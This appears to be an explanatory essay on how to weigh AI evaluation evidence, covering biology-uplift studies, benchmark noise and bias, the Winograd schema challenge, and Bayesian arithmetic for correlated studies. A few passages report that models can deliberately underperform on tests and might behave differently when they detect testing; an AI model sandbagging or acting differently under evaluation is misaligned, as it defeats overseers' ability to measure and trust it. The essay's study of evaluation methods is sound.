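# One decisive AI test or many weaker studies: how to weigh the evidence

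## What AI tests are asked to settle

AI evaluation is the practice of measuring what AI systems do and predicting what they will do, so that people can make decisions about using them. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines it in roughly these terms and includes the systems' effects on society. Some of these decisions are major. Developers test a new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a weapon, governments run their own tests, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of models whose capabilities pass a certain level. The evidence sometimes comes from one careful experiment and more often from many smaller, noisier results, and these do not always agree.

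Biology is a clear case of disagreement. Since early 2025, large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have beaten human experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a May 2026 feature in Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61%.

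The laboratory study *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus. Of these, 77 had AI models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks.

Like the trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied novices, but it used question sets and computer tasks instead of laboratory work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score. The two results therefore don't divide neatly into written tests that measure the models and a trial that measures the people who use them.

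The trial came closer than the written tests did to what people worry about, an amateur at a bench. But it was a single trial of models from mid-2025, with nine successes in total. When Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they found that those models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The many written tests mostly agree, but this is reassuring only if they are not all wrong in the same way.

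### Benchmarks, scores, environments and studies

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on current practice among AI developers, defines an evaluation as a structured test of a model's capabilities in some domain. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks that testers give to every model in the same way and mark with an answer key or marking scheme. The score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right. Burden and colleagues explain that keeping the conditions constant lets testers attribute any difference in results to the systems themselves.

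A test score is hard to interpret without knowing what blind guessing would earn. MMLU, a widely cited general knowledge benchmark from 2020, gives four options per question, so a model that guesses blindly gets about 25%. In the Virology Capabilities Test, the model sees between four and ten statements and must pick out all the true ones and no others. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so blind guessing earns between about 0.1% and 6%. An expert's score of 22% on that test is poor but well above chance.

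In the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except an AI model or a colleague. "Better than experts" therefore refers only to how those experts did on those questions within that time limit.

In a simulated task environment, the model carries out a task instead of answering questions. The standard example is a cyber range, a network of computers set up to resemble the target of an attack, which the model tries to break into by typing commands. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes a range with nine "flags", short pieces of text hidden at successive stages of an attack. The testers record how many the model reaches. A cyber range resembles real work more than a quiz does, but its designers still decide what the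 network contains and whether anyone is defending it.

An evaluation study is the whole piece of research around such tests, including choosing the tasks, running models or people through them and drawing a conclusion. Some studies contain no benchmark. For example, an uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI system and measures what they get done, rather than scoring the model itself.

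### Noise and bias

All of these measurements can be wrong, and they can be wrong in two quite different ways.

Noise is chance variation. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a certain kind of question correctly, and a tester picks $n$ such questions at random. The score will miss $p$ by a typical amount of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ and 100 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so two equally good models could easily finish several points apart. The tester needs four times as many questions to halve the error, so reducing it to 2.5 points takes 400 questions.

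The laboratory trial left a lot of statistical uncertainty. The completion rates for the core tasks were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79, and Hong and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for that ratio. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Two more finishers in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate. A larger trial of the same design would narrow the interval.

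Bias is error that leans in one direction every time. If each measurement is off by a constant amount $b$, and also by noise with variance $\sigma^2$, then the average of $n$ measurements has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Adding more data of the same kind shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so a tester who keeps doing it ends up with a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

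Biology benchmarks may lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency that its users take it to measure. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in technical language, and that readers then use the scores to predict how much a model would help a novice. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Adding more expert-written questions would not fix this. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a trial summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, compares the problem to memorising a driver's manual, after which a person may still be unable to drive.

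Bias also has more mundane sources. When benchmark questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory, and running the test again will reproduce the inflated score. The choice of material can also bias a test. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026. It warns that older benchmarks rely on images selected for scientific papers and so may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

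### Elicitation and saturation

Two further problems come up so often in AI testing that they have names of their own.

Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. It matters because a score depends on the set-up as well as the model. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and software tools around one leading model, without changing the model, and raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The earlier score was therefore not the model's limit.

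People can be bad at elicitation too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices working with models, perhaps because novices can overrule a correct answer or ask a poor question. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have helped if shown a photograph of a struggling cell culture. Whether this is a fault of the trial depends on whose use of AI it is meant to measure. Ordinary novices would also use models clumsily in real life, but a determined person with months to practise might do better.

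A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. MMLU is the usual example. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the best model scored 43.9% when the benchmark came out in 2020, and since 2024 leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that doesn't cheat cannot score much beyond 93%. A difference of a point or two in that range may well be noise.

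A benchmark can stop being useful for safety testing well before models reach its maximum score. Developers once relied on biology benchmarks to rule out danger, reasoning that a model that knew less than an expert could not help an amateur much. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, describes how this stopped working once models overtook the experts. A low score was fairly clear evidence that a model was safe, but a high score is less clear evidence that it is dangerous, because it leaves open whether an amateur in the lab can benefit from what the model knows.

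### Five kinds of claim

Much of the confusion in arguments about AI tests comes from treating different claims as one. Burden and colleagues note that regulators use the term "capability evaluations" when they want to know whether a system is safe to release, and businesses use it when they want to know whether a system can take over a task. It helps to separate five claims: a system can do something; it cannot do it; it changes what people achieve in the world; it is better than another system, or systems are improving faster than before; and it tends to behave in a certain way.

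A claim that a system can do something needs the least evidence. One genuine success is enough, provided that the scoring was correct and the model solved the task rather than finding the answer somewhere. In 2025, for example, the UK AI Security Institute tested the first model to complete any of its expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of human experience. A single success does not show how often the model would succeed.

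Showing that a system cannot do something is much harder. Of the first three flags in one of the same report's cyber ranges, models could increasingly complete the easiest but still rarely completed the second and third. These results fairly described the models of the time under the test's conditions. They could not show that better tools or a larger budget would have made no difference, and models released in 2026 have since completed entire ranges. A model can also score low because it refuses to answer or underperforms on purpose, and the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check for both before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

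Testing a claim about what AI helps people achieve requires human participants and a comparison group. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. Testing the models alone could not have produced that figure, because it would not have shown how well people do with only the internet. The study measured whether participants could write a feasible protocol, so it does not show whether they could recover the virus in a laboratory.

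It is easier to show that one AI system is better than another than to show that systems are improving faster. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long a human programmer would take, that each model can complete. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader from two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few remained to limit the estimate from above. One of METR's researchers said that adding or removing a single task might have moved the figure to 8 or 20 hours. Lee concludes that the model was better than its predecessors, but that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up, as it appeared to on a chart. A tester can show that one model is better by running both under the same conditions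 on a test that still separates them. Showing a change of pace requires several such measurements over time, each precise enough for the differences between them to be meaningful.

The last kind of claim concerns what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models can deliberately underperform on a test when told to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence of models doing so unprompted. A few trials settle whether a model can underperform, but finding out whether it tends to requires observing it across many ordinary situations where nobody has asked it to. A model that can tell a test from real use might also behave differently in the two.

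Developers already match evidence to claims, at least in part. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common procedures. In one, a developer compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe to release, and checks whether the new model scores consistently lower. In another, the developer tests for a particular skill that experts believe novices lack and would need to cause serious harm, and is reassured if the model lacks it too. In the most demanding, people attempt a simulated version of the dangerous task with and without the model, to see what difference it makes. A developer may start with the less demanding comparison and run the other tests only if the comparison doesn't settle the question.

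### One test or the balance of many

There remain two defensible ways of dealing with results that conflict.

One way to weigh the evidence is to find the best test and let it outweigh the rest. Weaker tests can share a bias. If every benchmark consists of expert-written questions, a tenth adds little to the first nine, and a large majority of the results may reflect the same fault. The laboratory trial instead measured novices doing laboratory work. Its result contradicted the researchers' own expectations. Righetti reports that it also surprised most of the specialists and practised forecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. There is a strong case for giving priority to a result that could have gone either way and that addresses the question people care about.

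The other way is to go by the balance of many results, on the ground that a single test rests on assumptions that may all fail at once. Too few participants might have finished the trial, they might have had too little practice, or the models might already have been out of date. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. A mix of written tests, simulations and experiments with people does not depend on one design, and testers can repeat the quicker parts for every new model.

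Righetti partly holds both views. In the post for METR, he accepts that randomised trials may be "first among equals" but still wants policymakers to look at the whole portfolio of evidence. That is sensible advice, but it leaves open how much weight each kind of evidence should get. An official deciding on safeguards still needs to know how far to rely on a result from nine finishers in one laboratory, and how many of the benchmarks on the other side are separate pieces of evidence.

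## The conditions under which one test can settle a question

Philosophers and scientists have argued for four centuries about whether one experiment can decide between rival explanations. Most of their arguments also apply to AI tests.

### Crucial experiments

In *The new Organon* (1620), the English philosopher Francis Bacon described "Instances of the Fingerpost", named after the signposts at forks in the road. They apply when something has two or more possible causes and the evidence so far fits each about equally well. The investigator then looks for an observation that would differ depending on which cause is the real one. Later writers called this a crucial experiment.

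In one of his examples, Bacon considered whether a body has weight because of its own nature or because the earth attracts it. If the earth attracts it, the pull should weaken with height. He therefore proposed comparing a clock driven by falling weights with a clock driven by a spring, first on the ground and then at the top of a tall steeple. If the weight-driven clock lost time at the top, the earth's attraction was the cause of weight.

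But suppose the two clocks had kept pace. Gravity at the top of a 100-metre steeple is weaker by about three parts in 100,000, far too little for any clock of Bacon's day to detect. The clocks would have agreed even though the earth does attract bodies, and anyone who trusted the test would have rejected a true hypothesis. The mistake would have come from an unstated assumption that a steeple is tall enough for the difference to show.

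### Duhem's objection

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, turned this kind of problem into a general objection at the start of the twentieth century. A hypothesis $H$ rarely implies anything observable by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ about the instruments, the set-up and the rest of the theory:

$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \rightarrow O.$$

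If the predicted observation $O$ fails to appear, all that follows is

$$\neg (H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n).$$

At least one item in the bracket is false, but the experiment does not show which. A scientist can give up $H$, or keep it and give up one of the assumptions. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel.

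Duhem's main example was an experiment on light that many physicists regarded as decisive. Newton and his followers held that light is a stream of particles, which implied that it travels faster in water than in air. The rival theory, that light is a wave, implied the opposite. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the two speeds with a rotating mirror and found that light travels more slowly in water.

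Duhem disagreed, for two reasons. First, the prediction about water also depended on assumptions about how matter attracts and repels particles of light, so a physicist could have kept the particles and revised those assumptions. Second, refuting the particle theory would prove the wave theory only if there were no third possibility. Physicists can't be sure they have listed every possible theory, whereas in geometry one of two contradictory statements must be true. James Clerk Maxwell had since shown that light might be an electromagnetic disturbance, a possibility neither side had considered. "The truth of a physical theory is not decided by heads or tails," Duhem wrote. Later physics supports this view, since in quantum theory light has properties of both particles and waves, and it still travels more slowly in water.

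AI tests have the same problem with auxiliary assumptions. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, but the prompt may also have been unclear, or the scoring program may have rejected a correct answer in an unexpected format. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls the mistake of ignoring such causes "auxiliary oversight". For example, a tester can study a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is grammatical, or by measuring which one it is more likely to write. Answering the question is a separate task, and a model that writes grammatically may still fail it.

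*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in social science, warns researchers not to treat one model's failure with one prompt as a failing of language models in general. It also warns against the opposite mistake of continuing to blame the prompt when the model is unsuited to the task, since researchers could spend a great deal of effort on an improvement that never comes. Duhem's objection lets anyone who believes in a model explain away every failure, so a tester needs some way to rule out that excuse.

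### Replies to Duhem

Some philosophers think Duhem went too far. Cassini (2015) re-examines the 1850 experiments of Foucault and Hippolyte Fizeau and argues that crucial experiments do exist. One can describe the result (light moves more slowly in water) without presupposing either theory, so the result still stands when theories change. Cassini still distinguishes confirming one theory against its rivals from having sufficient reason to accept it. This distinction seems right, and it suggests that we should not require a crucial experiment to prove a theory.

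In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) asked why some fields, such as molecular biology, moved so much faster than others. He thought it was because their researchers consistently followed a routine. They listed rival hypotheses, designed an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carried it out cleanly, and then started again with the hypotheses that remained.

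Platt's examples include Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl's experiment on how cells copy DNA, which has two strands. The original strands might stay together, they might separate and each pair with a new strand, or the cell might scatter pieces of them through both copies. Meselson and Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen until their DNA was heavy, then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. After one generation, all the DNA was of intermediate density. This excluded the first hypothesis, which predicted some heavy DNA and some light DNA. After another generation, half the DNA was light and half was still intermediate. Scattering would have made all of it a little lighter, so only separation remained.

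Platt also recommended holding several hypotheses at once, an idea from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had observed that researchers with a single hypothesis grow fond of it and start pressing the facts to fit. A company testing whether its own product is safe is at obvious risk of this. Rowland Davis (2006), in *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, notes severe criticism of Platt's article for its idealised picture of certain fields and for its history and philosophy. But even someone who doubts that molecular biologists really worked this way can find the routine useful for designing a test. It can only identify the best surviving explanation among those somebody thought of, so an unlisted rival could still be the correct one.

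A tester can often check auxiliary assumptions one at a time. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2019) gives an everyday example in *Severity*. Before a trip to Britain, Mayo steps on three scales with and without three one-pound books, and each scale correctly registers the extra three pounds. After the trip, all three show a gain of four to five pounds and still weigh the books correctly. Any one scale might be faulty, but to deny the weight gain, one has to believe that all three go wrong together, and only for objects whose weight nobody knows. An AI tester can run similar checks by giving the scoring program answers already known to be right or wrong, or by having a person complete the task in the same environment.

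### Severity

Mayo's larger project is to say when passing a test counts as evidence at all. Mayo (2024) starts from a minimal principle: there is no evidence for a claim if nobody has done anything that would have exposed its flaws. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, state the full requirement in two parts. A claim $C$ passes a severe test with result $x$ if

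1. $x$ agrees with $C$; and
2. if $C$ were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with $C$ less well than $x$ does.

The severity of the test is the probability in the second part. It depends on the test, the result and the claim together, and it is not the probability that the claim is true.

A tea-tasting experiment from the 1920s illustrates the calculation. Muriel Bristol-Roach said she could taste whether the milk had gone into the cup before the tea, and the statistician Ronald Fisher tested her. Mayo imagines a test with 16 cups, in which a guesser would get 9 or more right about 40% of the time. A score of 9 agrees with Bristol-Roach's claim, but a guesser would score lower only about 60% of the time, so the severity is only 0.6. A guesser would get all 16 right once in 65,536 attempts, so a perfect score would be a severe test. According to Mayo, Bristol-Roach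 got every cup right.

Mayo and Spanos also discuss a student who scores very high on a hard exam. The score is good evidence that the student has mastered the material, because someone who had not would be very unlikely to do so well. This makes the exam a severe test of the student. But if the exam had leaked into an AI model's training data, a high score would be unsurprising even without mastery of the material, so the exam would hardly test the model.

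Narrow claims are also much easier to test severely than broad ones. Newton's theory of gravity passed nearly every test for two centuries. Einstein's general relativity, which replaced it, implies almost the same results in nearly all of those tests, so they had little chance of exposing Newton's theory as false. They did severely test the narrower claim that Newton's equations give the planets' motions to within a small error. Likewise, "this model can answer these questions" is easier to test severely than "this model has common sense."

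### Five conditions for a decisive AI test

A decisive test is one whose possible results are each probable under one answer to a question and improbable under every serious rival answer. From the arguments above, an AI test needs to meet five conditions to qualify:

1. The tester fixes the claim before seeing any results.
2. The tester names the rival explanations for a good score and for a bad one, including dull ones such as memorised answers and faulty scoring.
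3. The claim and each of its rivals lead to sharply different results.
4. The tester checks the auxiliary assumptions separately from the main result.
5. The tester states beforehand how to read every possible outcome, including a middling score.

Mayo illustrates the need to fix the claim before the test with a joke about a Texan who fires at a barn and then paints targets around the bullet holes. Because he drew the targets afterward, the hits are no evidence that he can aim. Stating in advance how each result will be interpreted also helps, because it stops people from blaming the prompt only when they dislike the result.

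These conditions can be quite easy to meet when the claim is narrow. Suppose the claim is that a language model can add 12-digit numbers without a calculator, and the main rival is that it has memorised sums from its training data. There are nearly $10^{24}$ pairs of 12-digit numbers, so if the tester picks pairs at random, a model that can add will get nearly all the sums right, and a model that has only memorised sums will get nearly none. The tester confirms that the model has no access to a calculator and that the scoring program accepts correct sums written with commas. A near-perfect score then has an enormous likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the claim divided by its probability under the rival. A score of 40% would mean that the model has a method that often fails, and the next test might compare sums that involve carrying with sums that do not.

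The condition about rival explanations is the one nobody can fully check, because even a careful tester may leave out the explanation that turns out to matter. The designers of a once-famous AI test discovered this.

### The Winograd schema challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. Programs had gotten through such conversations by using jokes and evading questions. Levesque wanted questions that a machine could not evade and whose answers anyone could grade.

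A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) gives this example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." "It" is obviously the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a pair in which town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it.

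Any cue that does not depend on the changed word, such as the order of the nouns, points to the same answer in both sentences of a pair, so it must be wrong in one of them. If the tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, a program that relies on such a cue will be right half the time, the same as if it had guessed.

Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude questions that could be answered from simple associations between words. They ruled out a pair in which some women stop taking pills because "they" are either pregnant or carcinogenic, since only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic. In another pair, a racecar zooms past a school bus. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck because people so often mention racecars and speed together. They called a schema that passed these checks "Google-proof", meaning that no one could find the answer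 by searching a large body of text.

All this made the challenge look decisive. People should score close to 100% and guessers 50%. Levesque and colleagues thought that 50 questions, which would take a person about 25 minutes, would be enough to rule out guessing. They were right, since a guesser would get 45 or more correct only about twice in a billion attempts. They had also listed the other ways they could think of to score well without thinking, and designed the sentences so that a program using any of them would do poorly. They believed that the only way left to pass was to have background knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life, and to reason with it. The strongest version of their claim was that anything that passed would very probably be thinking as people do. They settled for the weaker claim that it would be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people.

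### How language models passed

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount the challenge's later history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The only contest took place in 2016, with six systems and a preliminary round of 60 pronoun questions taken from ordinary texts. The best system got 58%. The organisers awarded no prize, and the challenge's own page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, records that they never held the second round. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance on the original collection did so in 2018, with a score of 57.1%. On the standard set of 273 sentences, where people score about 95%, one system reached 72.5% in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November.

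The successful systems were language models, which learn to predict words by training on large amounts of text. Typically, researchers put each candidate noun in place of the pronoun and chose the version the model rated more probable. Further training on similar puzzles raised the scores. The model that scored 90.1% had trained on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 puzzles written by crowd workers.

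Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the three people who wrote the 2012 proposal, reviewed the outcome with Kocijan and other colleagues in 2022. They concluded that the challenge had been easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but had not adequately tested common-sense reasoning.

Some of their reasons concern the questions. Other researchers had found that word associations gave away the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. This flaw cannot explain the high scores, because a program that got those 37 right and guessed at the rest would score about 57%. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues made a broader critique, blaming lax scoring, leftover cues and knowledge that had leaked from the training data. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing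 models fell significantly. Leakage was certainly possible. The test's designers called for a hidden set of questions in their 2012 proposal, but they printed dozens of schemas with answers in that paper and put most of their schemas on the web.

The other reasons would apply even if the questions were flawless. A person who knows that big things don't fit into small containers can use this knowledge to pack a van, follow a story or interpret a pronoun, but a model trained on pronoun puzzles may be able to use it only for those puzzles. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the correct explanation for their choice. The schemas also covered only part of common sense, and just one involved reasoning about what somebody knows of another person's beliefs.

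The test did not meet the condition that all rival explanations be named. Levesque and colleagues called a statistical solution to the councillors example "wildly implausible", but they had in mind fairly simple statistics, such as how often two words appear near each other. They did not consider a system that learns much richer patterns from vast amounts of text, practises on thousands of similar puzzles and becomes very good at pronouns without being able to reason reliably about the world. Such a system would probably pass, so a pass does not distinguish common sense from this rival, however well the test rules out guessing.

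The 2012 paper also leaves unclear how the test's results should be interpreted. In one place it is neutral about method and accepts that statistical approaches might win. In another it says that systems using statistics alone would go against the spirit of the test. When a largely statistical system did pass, supporters and sceptics could both cite it.

The authors did change their minds about what a pass would mean, so it is fair to wonder whether they changed the standard after the fact. But the objection was older than the result. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that clever engineers would find tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored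 72.5%.

None of this proves that the models which passed lacked common sense. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the critique by Elazar and colleagues covered systems trained on labelled examples, not later models that did well without such training. The 2022 verdict is also about models of that period. The challenge remained informative about the narrower question of whether a system can resolve this kind of pronoun nearly as well as a person, and the answer to that question had plainly changed between 2016 and 2019.

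Some researchers suggested in 2013 that systems should also have to explain their answers. The organisers decided against it because they saw no clear way to mark an explanation. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that the requirement would have delayed the challenge's defeat, and that their paper would instead have been about how hard the answers were to grade.

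## The arithmetic of one strong result and many weak ones

Few tests meet all five conditions for a decisive test, so people usually have to weigh one fairly strong result against several weaker ones. If the results are independent, combining them takes only multiplication. But results are rarely independent, and the corrections for dependence can be enormous.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose an official wants to know whether a new AI model can carry out some dangerous task unaided, and before any testing puts the chance at 20%. The odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the odds the official should hold after seeing a result:

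$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}.$$

Here $H$ is the claim that the model can do the task and $E$ is the test result. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1 + o)$.

Suppose the model passes a test that 60% of capable models would pass and only 2% of incapable ones. The likelihood ratio is 30, so the odds that the model is capable rise from 0.25 to 7.5, and the probability rises to about 88%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100 models like this one, 20 would be capable. On average, 12 of those 20 would pass, along with 1.6 of the other 80, so about 88% of the models that pass would be capable.

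The starting point matters as well as the ratio. Someone who began at 1% would reach only 23% after the same pass.

Suppose that instead of this test the official has ten weak studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the claim. One study alone would raise the probability from 20% to only 27%. But if the studies are independent, their ratios multiply, giving a combined ratio of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The odds become 14.4 and the probability about 94%, so the ten weak studies together are stronger evidence than the strong test. Nine would also be stronger than the test, but eight would not, because their combined ratio is only about 26.

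The multiplication requires the studies to be independent in the sense that, if we already knew whether the claim was true, learning the error in one study would not help us predict the error in another. Good studies of a true claim will still tend to agree, and that agreement doesn't violate the requirement.

### Studies that share their errors

Studies often share a source of error, such as a set of questions or a way of choosing participants. Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two studies. If each study has error variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ studies has variance

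$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent studies would have. The effective number of studies is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

Medical trials have the same problem when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment, because patients in one clinic resemble each other. Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues (2024) excluded such trials from *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, their study of trials with more than 10,000 participants, because the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of participants.

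We can convert the effective number into a likelihood ratio under some assumptions. Suppose that each study's result is normally distributed, with one mean if the claim is true and another if it is false, and that the variance and the correlation are the same in both cases. Suppose also that every pair of studies has the same correlation and that all the results happen to be equal. If each result has a likelihood ratio of $\lambda$ by itself, together they have a ratio of $\lambda^{n_{\text{eff}}}$.

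For ten studies with $r = 0.5$, the effective number is 10 divided by 5.5, or about 1.8. The combined ratio is then only 2.1, so the official's probability is 34% instead of 94%.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of studies | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 58 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 68% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 34% |
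| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 28% |

Most of the loss in evidential strength happens at low correlations. A correlation of 0.02 is enough to reduce the ten studies to the level of the single strong test, and I doubt anyone could detect one that small in a set of ten.

More studies of the same kind don't help much either. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand studies count as slightly less than two independent ones, and the official could never get beyond 36%.

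In practice, the official does not know the value of $r$. Estimating it properly would require a record of past studies on questions whose answers later became clear. Without that record, it is probably best to try several values and check whether the conclusion stays the same, which in this example it does not.

### When agreement is too good

It is convenient to assume that errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, but some shared faults don't fit this assumption because they occur rarely and affect every result when they do.

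Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out how this affects unanimous evidence. One of their examples is a police line-up. Drawing on experiments with staged crimes, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are badly biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that witnesses in those line-ups pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

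Starting from a 50% chance of guilt, three witnesses who all identify the suspect raise the probability to about 94%, its highest point. A fourth lowers it slightly, and by the tenth it is below 60%. If each witness has roughly an even chance of recognising the culprit, all ten are unlikely to succeed, so a biased line-up becomes the more likely explanation. If 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant whom all the judges voted to condemn.

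The official's ten studies have the same weakness. Suppose each is pass or fail, with a 60% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, which gives the ratio of 1.5. All ten would pass only 0.6% of the time even if the claim were true. If there is also a 1% chance that the studies share a fault that makes them all pass, the combined likelihood ratio falls from 58 to about 1.6.

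Eight passes and two failures would be much better evidence, because this fault could not have produced them. Their likelihood ratio is $1.5^8 / 1.5^2$, or about 11, which raises the official's probability to 74%. This assumes that the fault always produces a pass. If it only made passes more common, a mixed result would not rule it out.

### The chance that the test is broken

A single strong test also has a hidden weakness, which a similar calculation can show. Let $s$ be the probability that the model passes a working test if the claim is true, and $a$ the probability that it passes if the claim is false. With $s = 0.9$ and $a = 0.01$, the likelihood ratio is 90, and a pass would raise the official's probability for the claim from 20% to 96%. This is a severe test in the previous section's sense, because the model would fail it 99% of the time if the claim were false.

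But suppose there is a probability $f$ that the test is broken, meaning that its result has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. The scoring program might accept any answer in the right format, for example. If a broken test gives a pass with probability $q$, the likelihood ratio of a pass is

$$LR = \frac{(1-f)s + fq}{(1-f)a + fq}.$$

With $f = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$, the likelihood ratio is 0.86 divided by 0.059, or about 15. A 10% chance of a fault has cut the ratio by five sixths, and the official's probability is now 78%.

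The reason is that the denominator, the chance that an incapable model passes, comes mostly from broken tests. An incapable model would pass a working test 1% of the time, but there is a 5% chance that the test is broken and gives a pass anyway. Making the test so hard that no incapable model could pass a working version raises the ratio only to about 17, while halving the chance of a fault raises it to more than 25.

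The strength of a pass also depends on whether faults cause passes or failures. If they always cause failures, $q$ is zero and a pass keeps its full ratio of 90. If they always cause passes, the ratio drops to about 8. A tester who can't reduce the number of faults may still be able to design the test so that the likely ones cause a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to DNA evidence. The chance that two unrelated people share a profile may be one in a billion. But if a laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every 1,000 comparisons between different people, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is about 1,000, however rare the profile is.

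### A second run or a second test

The obvious response to doubt about a test is to do it again. Suppose the official has the model take the same test twice and it passes both times. Suppose also that a fault stays in place between runs, so that a broken test which gave a pass the first time will do so the second time. If the results of a working test vary independently from run to run, the combined likelihood ratio is

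$$\frac{(1-f)s^2 + fq}{(1-f)a^2 + fq} \approx 15.6.$$

One pass gave 14.6, so the second run has added almost nothing. It has made luck a less likely explanation, but luck was never the main worry, and the run did nothing to rule out the possible fault.

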